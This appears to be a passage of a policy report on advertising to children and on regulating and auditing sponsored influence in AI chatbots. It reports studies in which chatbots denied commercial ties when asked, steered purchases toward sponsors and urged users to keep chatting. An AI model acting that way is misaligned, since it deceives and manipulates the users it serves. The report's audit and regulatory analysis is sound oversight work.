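### Where the advertising went

American food companies spent $1.79 billion on marketing to people aged 2 to 17 in 2009, according to the FTC. This was 19.5% less than in 2006, mainly because they had cut television spending. Over the same three years, they increased spending on online, mobile and viral marketing by 50%.

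The most dramatic figures came from fast-food chains, whose spending on new media aimed at children under 12 rose by 434%, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Food marketing expenditures aimed at youth* (2013). But this was an increase of only $13.5 million, from about $3 million to about $17 million. The chains increased their television spending by $63 million, nearly five times as much, so they were adding new media to their television advertising rather than replacing television.

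Companies also advertised through online games. Under the 2006 pledge, a company could either feature only healthier products in its games or add messages about a healthy lifestyle. A game built around a sugary cereal might therefore have been acceptable if it also encouraged children to exercise. The present rules allow only products that meet the nutrition criteria.

Influencers are harder to cover with advertising restrictions. *#junkfluenced* examined posts from 2021 and 2022 by influencers popular with Canadian children aged 10 to 12. Most of the food and drink they promoted was unhealthy, and fast-food restaurants dominated. Since January 2026 the American pledge has named video-sharing and gaming platforms, including the paid influencers on them. It doesn't cover a video in which someone eats a branded burger without payment or encouragement from the company. FoodNavigator's *Food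 companies further limit advertising to children across digital media* (2026) cites a study in which most children saw branded food on YouTube, but only 17% of the branded food they saw in thumbnails (video preview images) counted as advertising.

*Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*, a 2026 study of videos starring children, found that open product promotion brought no more views or reactions than usual, but staged conflict and emotional scenes brought more. A creator who earns money from attention therefore has more reason to put a child through a staged argument than to have her open another toy, and limits on product promotion would not reduce that incentive.

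These figures don't prove that restrictions caused the shift. Children were moving online, and companies would have followed them anyway. By 2021, American 8- to 12-year-olds spent about five and a half hours a day on screens for entertainment, only 71 minutes of it watching television on a television set. Researchers could estimate how much of the shift the restrictions caused by comparing how quickly advertising moved online for restricted products and for unrestricted ones, such as toys.

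An assistant company could do something similar by replacing labelled ads with commissions. In the earlier camping example, a thousand ad views bring in $40. If the company instead earned 2% on each $200 tent bought through the chat, ten sales would bring in the same amount. There would be no ad to label, and the company would profit directly when users bought what the answer recommended.

OpenAI tried commissions before it sold ads. In September 2025 it began letting Americans buy some products within ChatGPT and charged sellers a fee on each purchase. It said the fee didn't affect which products ChatGPT showed. A year later it took a step towards brand partnerships by testing Sponsored Agents, which let a business sponsor the agent that the user talks to. OpenAI made neither move to escape a restriction on ads. Paid brand appearances in ChatGPT's ordinary conversation, like product placement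 in films, are only a possibility, and OpenAI's present promises seem to rule them out.

### Why a company may prefer not to know a child's age

KidsCom, one of the first websites for children, began in 1995 as a test site for a large consumer-goods company that wanted to know whether children were online. In May 1996 a campaign group, the Center for Media Education, asked the FTC to investigate how the site collected children's information. The FTC brought no case, partly because KidsCom had changed its practices, but warned that collecting data in this way could break the law. The agency later found that 89% of children's websites collected personal information. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998.

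COPPA requires a service to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed at children and to others that have "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. Since 2013, personal information has included cookies and device numbers that track someone across websites. Getting a parent's consent is difficult and rarely worth the cost for a free service. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, therefore describe COPPA as a de facto ban on personalised advertising on free children's services.

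The actual-knowledge rule gives a service for the general public a reason not to find out how old its users are. If a shopping site asks for a date of birth and an 11-year-old answers truthfully, the site must get her parents' consent or stop collecting her data. If it never asks, it can usually go on tracking her and showing her personalised ads. It can also say that users must be at least 13 and accept whatever date they type, which encourages children to lie.

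YouTube required account holders to be at least 13, although some of its most popular channels showed nursery rhymes and toys. In 2018 a coalition of campaign groups, including Fairplay, complained to the FTC. Fairplay's *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* says Google denied YouTube was for children while charging premium prices for ads on children's channels. Google also told advertisers that YouTube was the new Saturday morning cartoons. The FTC used YouTube's claims to advertisers as evidence that it knew children were watching.

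### What the YouTube settlement did to children's videos

In September 2019 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $170 million, then the largest penalty under COPPA. YouTube also agreed to have channel owners identify videos made for children, and to stop collecting personal information from anyone who watched them. It made the changes worldwide in January 2020. Advertisers could still match ads to the video, but not to the individual viewer.

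YouTube also turned off comments, notifications and saved playlists for these videos, and built software to detect mislabelled ones. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the settlement required neither change. Channel owners could face penalties of up to $42,530 for each mislabelled video. The Center for Digital Democracy, another of the groups behind the complaint, accused Google of shifting the burden of its own violation onto independent video makers.

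Johnson and colleagues studied 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. They compared how children's channels changed after the settlement with how other channels changed over the same period. The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* gives these results:

| Measure | Change on children's channels, relative to other channels |
|---|---|
| Videos released | −18% |
| Share of original content | −9% |
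| Share of videos captioned by hand | −28% |
| Viewers' ratings | −9% |
| Views | −20% |

In the working paper, channels that had made videos for both children and older viewers cut the share made for children from about 26% to 17%. Small channels lost the most viewers. The largest quarter of children's channels had no significant fall in views, so the biggest producers ended up with a larger share of the audience.

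Lost advertising revenue probably explains much of the fall in production. Ad prices had dropped by 60% to 90% for some channel owners who had tried turning off personalised ads. But YouTube removed personalised recommendations at the same time, which made small channels harder to find, so Johnson and colleagues can't separate the two effects. The pandemic could also have distorted the comparison if it changed children's viewing more than other people's.

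A 20% fall in views isn't necessarily bad for children, who may have spent the time on something better. The fall in original content seems a clearer loss, at least for those who kept watching. As at Montreal's private television stations after Quebec's ban, less advertising money coincided with less material for children.

YouTube had said it would not allow personalised ads on children's videos, but researchers managed to place them there in an experiment described in *Marketing to Children Through Online Targeted Advertising* (2023).

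Penalties have since grown. In 2022, Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $275 million. In 2025, Disney agreed to pay $10 million over YouTube videos it hadn't labelled as made for children. TikTok and its owner agreed in August 2026 to pay $400 million, 70 times the Musical.ly penalty. According to *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025), the FTC alleged that even TikTok's mode for children had illegally collected and shared their information.

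The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025. A company now generally needs separate parental consent before it gives a child's data to other companies for targeted advertising. The amendment kept the actual-knowledge test. In March 2026 the Senate passed a bill to extend COPPA's protections to people under 17.

### How an assistant company could adapt to data law

OpenAI already tries to predict which ChatGPT users are under 18, so it hasn't chosen to stay ignorant of their ages. But if a law punished only companies that knowingly favoured sponsors in their assistants' answers, a company would have a reason not to test its newest model for this bias. This is only a possibility, but it suggests that a rule should require the test rather than apply only once the company knows the result.

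OpenAI's main way of choosing ads, matching them to the current conversation, might also survive a ban on personalised advertising, depending on the law's wording. After the settlement, YouTube could still match an ad to a video about dinosaurs because that required no data about the viewer. But a conversation with ChatGPT about a user's debts or her daughter's birthday reveals far more about her than her choice of video would. If a law exempted ads based on what is on the screen, OpenAI could stop using past chats and still match ads to very personal information.

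An assistant company could also follow YouTube in giving worse service to less profitable users. OpenAI already gives free users fewer messages if they turn ads off. If a law banned ads for some group of users, the company might cut their free messages too.

### Lobbying and lawsuits

Companies have also fought restrictions directly. Their lobbying helped to defeat KidVid, and Irwin Toy's challenge to Quebec's ban reached Canada's Supreme Court. Self-regulation can give them an argument against new laws. BBB National Programs' *The MAHA Report and Child-Directed Food Advertising* responds to an American government report by suggesting that its authors may not have known about the food pledge. It notes that most participating companies no longer advertise to children at all. This is true, but Powell and colleagues found that nearly all the food ads children still see come during programmes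 not aimed at children.

OpenAI could oppose a proposed law with its argument about wide access, and could also point to its own principles, as the food companies point to their pledge. A lawsuit over limits on chatbot advertising is only a possibility so far. In the United States, a company would probably rely on the First Amendment, as tobacco companies did in Massachusetts. Its case would be stronger against a ban on labelled ads than against a rule requiring labels.

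## What rules now apply to advertising in chatbots, and how they could be enforced

Most of the laws that apply to ads in chatbots predate those ads. Regulators in the United States and the European Union can already act against hidden or misleading ads, and legislators in both places are considering more specific rules. None of these rules will achieve much unless someone outside the company that runs the chatbot can tell when a sponsor has influenced an answer.

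### American law

The FTC can stop deceptive practices by companies that run chatbots, as it can with any other business. In 2020 the comparison website LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 after the FTC accused it of selling places in its rankings of student loans and other financial products while calling the rankings objective. A company that took money from hotels and presented its travel assistant's recommendations as impartial would be doing much the same.

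Deception law can also make a company's voluntary promises enforceable. OpenAI chose to promise that ads never influence ChatGPT's answers. The FTC could treat that promise as deceptive if it were false, but the agency would first have to discover that it was.

The closest official guidance concerns web search. In 2001 the campaign group Commercial Alert complained to the FTC that search engines weren't clearly labelling paid results. FTC staff brought no case, but in 2002 they wrote to search companies, advising them to distinguish paid results clearly from the rest. They wrote again in 2013 because ads had become harder to tell apart from other results. They recommended prominent shading or a border as well as a clear label, and said that a voice assistant should disclose paid results aloud. But Google dropped the shading behind its ads within a year. The letters were only advice, so the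 FTC would have to bring a deception case against a company that ignored them.

Product placement is a less encouraging precedent. In 2005 the FTC rejected Commercial Alert's request to make television programmes identify paid placements as advertising, partly because programmes make few claims about the products placed in them. This reason applies less to an assistant, which usually explains why it recommends a product.

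In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. Such orders gather information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports a newer investigation, which the agency confirmed on 30 September 2026. It concerns risks to consumers in general rather than advertising.

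States have passed more laws than Congress, mostly about problems other than advertising. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states. California's SB 243, which doesn't regulate ads, requires companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, and to remind minors of this every three hours. According to Gluck and Fryc, the laws and bills that restrict attempts to prolong conversations commonly forbid chatbots to urge users to stay. Many of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested urged users to stay.

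Utah's HB 452 regulates ads only in mental-health chatbots. These chatbots must label ads and can't use what the user types to choose them. A user in Utah who describes her panic attacks to ChatGPT instead doesn't have this legal protection and depends on OpenAI's own policy.

### Bills on chatbot advertising

Six days after OpenAI announced its plans for ads, Senator Edward Markey asked the heads of seven AI companies how they would protect users if they put ads in chatbots, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). His letter to OpenAI warned that ads could exploit users' emotional connection with ChatGPT.

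Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act has since passed a Senate committee. The findings in the bill's U.S. Congress text describe ads within a chatbot's responses and subtler steering that results from how a company trained the model. According to Senator Markey's office, the bill would let companies use what minors type only to answer them and deal with safety problems, so a company couldn't use a minor's conversation to choose an ad. Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), would ban advertising targeted at children and require independent audits of certain AI systems.

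The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would protect adults too. Representative Seth Magaziner introduced the bill on 25 August, according to his office's *Magaziner Introduces Bill* (2026). It would require a company whose assistant has more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose when a commercial deal has influenced an answer. This would include answers that leave out a rival's product because of a deal, and answers that rely on a system prompt or training data that a sponsor paid for.

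If a user asked, the company would also have to say whether any reply in the conversation was sponsored. It couldn't instruct the model to deny a commercial relationship. The chatbot in Tang and colleagues' study denied one when a participant asked. The company would also have to keep an up-to-date internal register of every deal that influences answers, which the FTC could presumably demand to see in an investigation.

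The FTC and the states could enforce the law, and injured users could sue for their losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A court could triple the amount if the company broke the law knowingly. In the earlier example, a company earned an extra $20,000 from a million tilted answers. If twenty users each won the full $1,000, the company would lose that gain.

The bill might not cover a company that keeps whichever version of its model earns the most from ads, since no deal with an advertiser would mention the answers. It also defines sponsored content as part of the AI's response, so it may not cover ChatGPT's ads, which OpenAI already labels and places separately below the answers.

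### European law

The European Commission announced in August 2026 that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, has its strictest rules for services of this size. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI must now assess the risks of ChatGPT's search function, pay for independent audits, and give outsiders access to data. But they add that the 159.1 million Europeans who use the search function are only some of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), so it is too early to judge the results.

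The DSA also requires very large search engines that show ads to keep a public archive of them, including who paid and when each ad ran. A sentence in a chatbot's answer would arguably belong in the archive if a sponsor paid for it, but an answer that favours a product without any specific payment would not.

The DSA bans ads based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Profiling means using personal data to work out things about someone, such as their interests. It also bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, for users of any age. But both bans apply only to online platforms, which are services such as social networks that publish what their users post. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, so the bans probably don't cover its ads.

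Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Slanted advice about a $7 book would fall far short of that threshold, but steering someone who has just gambled away his savings towards a payday loan might meet it. It is less clear whether a small loss to each of a million people would count, as it can under the FTC's unfairness test. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising practices that comply with the law aren't harmful manipulation in themselves.

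*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) argues that European regulators focus on whether AI output is accurate, and so deal poorly with output that misleads in subtler ways. The selling chatbots in the e-book experiment are a good example, because they rarely contradicted the catalogue.

Europe's law on unfair commercial practices fits hidden advertising better. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the law applies to any business that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the business is based. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes giving search results without clearly disclosing that a company paid to appear or to rank higher. A regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm. Someone who asks ChatGPT to find her a tent is clearly searching for one, though OpenAI could argue that a recommendation in a conversation isn't a search result.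 The *Digital Fairness Act Series* on the law firm blog Inside Privacy similarly applies the same law's rules on fake reviews to AI-driven search.

On 11 November, the Commission proposed replacing this law with the Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would extend the DSA's two bans on profiling-based ads to businesses that aren't online platforms. It would also ban manipulative design in any company's website or app. In some cases that affect much of the EU, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

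The protection for minors would still apply only when the company is reasonably certain of the user's age, and the company wouldn't have to collect more data to find out. Like the actual-knowledge rule in American children's data law, this gives a company a reason to avoid learning users' ages. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves it out.

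The proposal also covers features that encourage excessive use, including some AI interactions, but mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) compares this to cookie banners, which left users to protect their own privacy. The Commission had considered requiring such features to be off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt companies' business models. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply only a year after the final law enters into force.

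### OpenAI's limits on age and topic

For now, the main protection for teenagers who use ChatGPT is OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI shows no ads to people who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, and it shows no ads near topics such as health, mental health and politics. It announced these limits for the test period and said it would expand as its safeguards improved. The commitments it describes as permanent cover independent answers, private conversations and users' control, but not these two limits.

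OpenAI has said that it estimates age from signals such as how long an account has existed, when it is usually active, and the age its owner gave. Any such system mistakes some teenagers for adults and some adults for teenagers, and reducing one error usually increases the other. OpenAI's advertising policy doesn't include figures for either error, so the numbers below are invented, for a case in which 10 million teenagers and 90 million adults use the plans with ads.

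| Setting | Teenagers identified | Adults mistaken for teenagers | Teenagers who see ads | Adults who see none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 5% | 1 million | 4.5 million |
| Strict | 98% | 15% | 200,000 | 13.5 million |

At $1.70 a year per user, the company would lose about $15 million a year in advertising to adults under the strict setting. It would also earn nothing from the extra 800,000 teenagers that setting identified, so it has two financial reasons to prefer the lenient one.

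An adult who sees no ads because of a mistake has little to complain about, but she would mind more if the company also restricted what the chatbot would discuss with her. A regulator could therefore require the strict setting for ads and let the company use a more lenient one for other restrictions.

Under the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published in September, protections for minors would apply to every user of a general chatbot unless the company had established that the user was over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). These protections cover such things as addictive design and purchases. The same approach would work for ads, but adults would have to prove their age, and some would reasonably object to giving an AI company their identity documents.

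Topics are also hard to classify. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how a language model can reliably recognise a sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. A woman who asks for loose trousers to wear after an operation is shopping, but she has also revealed something about her health. OpenAI's examples of sensitive topics don't include money trouble, although Wu and colleagues found some of the worst recommendations on that topic.

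An auditor could test the topic limit by writing a few thousand borderline messages, having people judge which are sensitive, and counting how many of those trigger an ad.

### What each remedy would let someone check

| Remedy | What to check | Who could check | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on paid content | Whether every paid mention has a label that users notice | Anyone, for visible ads; a regulator, for hidden ones | Screenshots, user tests and a register of deals |
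| Separate ad and answer systems | Whether ads or advertising revenue affect the answering model | An auditor with access inside the company | Data flows, training rewards and launch records |
| Outside audits of answers | Whether recommendations shift towards sponsors | Independent auditors or researchers | Matching replies with and without a sponsor |
| Duty to act in the user's interest | Whether the assistant recommended a worse option that paid more | Courts and regulators | The conversation, the available options and what each one paid |
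| No ads for minors | How many minors see ads | A regulator or auditor | Predictions for a sample of users whose ages are known |
| Ban on paid influence in answers | Whether anyone paid to affect an answer | A regulator | Contracts and payment records |

Labels are the cheapest remedy, but the one in the e-book experiment did little to change what people chose. A rule could at least make sure that people notice them. A regulator could show chatbot replies to a sample of users and require that nine in ten recognise the ads, rather than prescribe a font size. The labelled article in Amazeen and Wojdynski's study would have fallen far short of that threshold.

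Separating the ad system from the answers prevents the most direct kind of influence. An auditor who can read the code can check whether advertisers' text ever reaches the model that writes the answers. The auditor would also need the launch records to see how the company chose between versions of that model. A rule could forbid staff to consider advertising revenue when choosing, but they could get nearly the same result by favouring the version that leads to more conversations about shopping. The auditor would therefore have to look at every measure they used.

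### How many conversations an audit would need

Suppose an auditor suspects that an assistant favours a tent maker that pays the company running the assistant. She writes many questions about camping and asks each one twice, first with the tent maker's deal in force and then with it switched off. She records whether each reply recommends the sponsor's tent. If the true rates are 25% with the deal and 20% without it, that difference of 5 percentage points would add 50,000 recommendations over a million conversations about tents.

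A model can answer the same question differently each time, so some pairs of replies will disagree by chance. The number of pairs she needs is roughly

*n = 7.85 × (c − d²) / d²*

Here *d* is the shift she wants to detect, and *c* is the share of pairs in which only one of the two replies recommends the sponsor. The 7.85 comes from two common choices in statistics, a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no bias and an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real.

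If every question has the same chance of producing a recommendation, *c* is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 0.35. She then needs 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 pairs (2,180 replies). In practice, some questions will nearly always produce a recommendation for the sponsor's tent and others hardly ever will, so the two replies will differ in fewer pairs and she will need a smaller sample.

| Shift to detect | Pairs needed if 35% disagree | Pairs needed if 15% disagree |
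|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 270 | 110 |
| 5 points | 1,090 | 460 |
| 2 points | 6,860 | 2,940 |

In an audit of 1,100 pairs, she might find 220 that favour the sponsor only when the deal is on and 165 that do so only when it is off. If the deal made no difference, these 385 pairs should split about evenly. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

Grading errors make the audit harder. If the grader misjudges one in ten of the replies that recommend the sponsor and one in ten of those that don't, the 5-point shift looks like 4 points and the auditor needs about 1,970 pairs. This matters because Maier and colleagues got very different rates from different grading models. Searching for the name of the tent in each reply's final recommendation would be more reliable than asking a model for its overall impression.

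Testing many sponsors separately also takes more data. With 20 sponsors and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the auditor should expect one false alarm even if the company is honest. Keeping the overall risk near 5% would take a stricter standard and about 2,080 pairs per sponsor. To test only whether sponsors benefit on average, she needs roughly 1,100 pairs in total, spread across all 20.

A few thousand replies cost very little, so the main obstacle is getting a version of the assistant without the sponsor's influence. If a travel site promotes hotels through its system prompt, an auditor with the prompt could delete one line and run the test. For ChatGPT, the auditor would need OpenAI to provide a version unaffected by the sponsorship deal. Even then, the test would miss any bias that both versions shared.

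Researchers without inside access could use the DSA's public archive to find out when a tent maker began advertising. They could then compare how often the assistant recommended its tents before and after that date, and whether recommendations for tent makers that didn't advertise changed in the same way. This is weaker evidence, because a company may start a campaign just as it releases a better tent, which an unbiased assistant would also recommend more often. The researchers would have to collect replies regularly, since they can't query last month's model. They should also use ordinary accounts, so that the company running the assistant can't give them special treatment.

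### A duty to the user, or a ban

Many professionals already have a duty to put the client first. A lawyer can't let payment from the other side lead her to recommend a worse settlement. A similar duty for AI assistants would cover influence that labels and separate systems don't address, including the slanted questions in Li's experiment.

A duty to act in the user's interest would be hard to apply because someone must decide what that interest is. Nobody can say which of ten decent tents is best for a particular family, and a company that could be sued over every recommendation might stop making any. A narrower duty would forbid the company to let its earnings affect the choice, and a paired audit could test whether it complied. Courts could reserve the broader duty for clear cases, such as a chatbot recommending a flight that costs twice as much for no benefit.

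The law should judge what the assistant does rather than what the company told it to do. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests mostly made GPT-5.1 recommend the sponsor more. A company could cite such an instruction as proof of good faith. The duty would be especially valuable for shopping agents, because a user who lets an agent spend her money may never see the alternatives.

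A ban on all ads in assistants would be the easiest rule to check, since anyone who saw an ad would have found a violation. But it would remove the clearly labelled ads that help pay for free access, and it would probably face a First Amendment challenge in the United States. Consumer and child-advocacy groups already plan for such lawsuits. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, say they drafted their model law to withstand constitutional challenges after industry groups sued over other technology-safety laws.

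A ban on paid influence within answers would still allow labelled ads. It would also be easier to defend in an American court, particularly where the influence is hidden and therefore likely to be deceptive. The ban would have to cover commissions as well as advertising fees, or companies could switch from fees to commissions.
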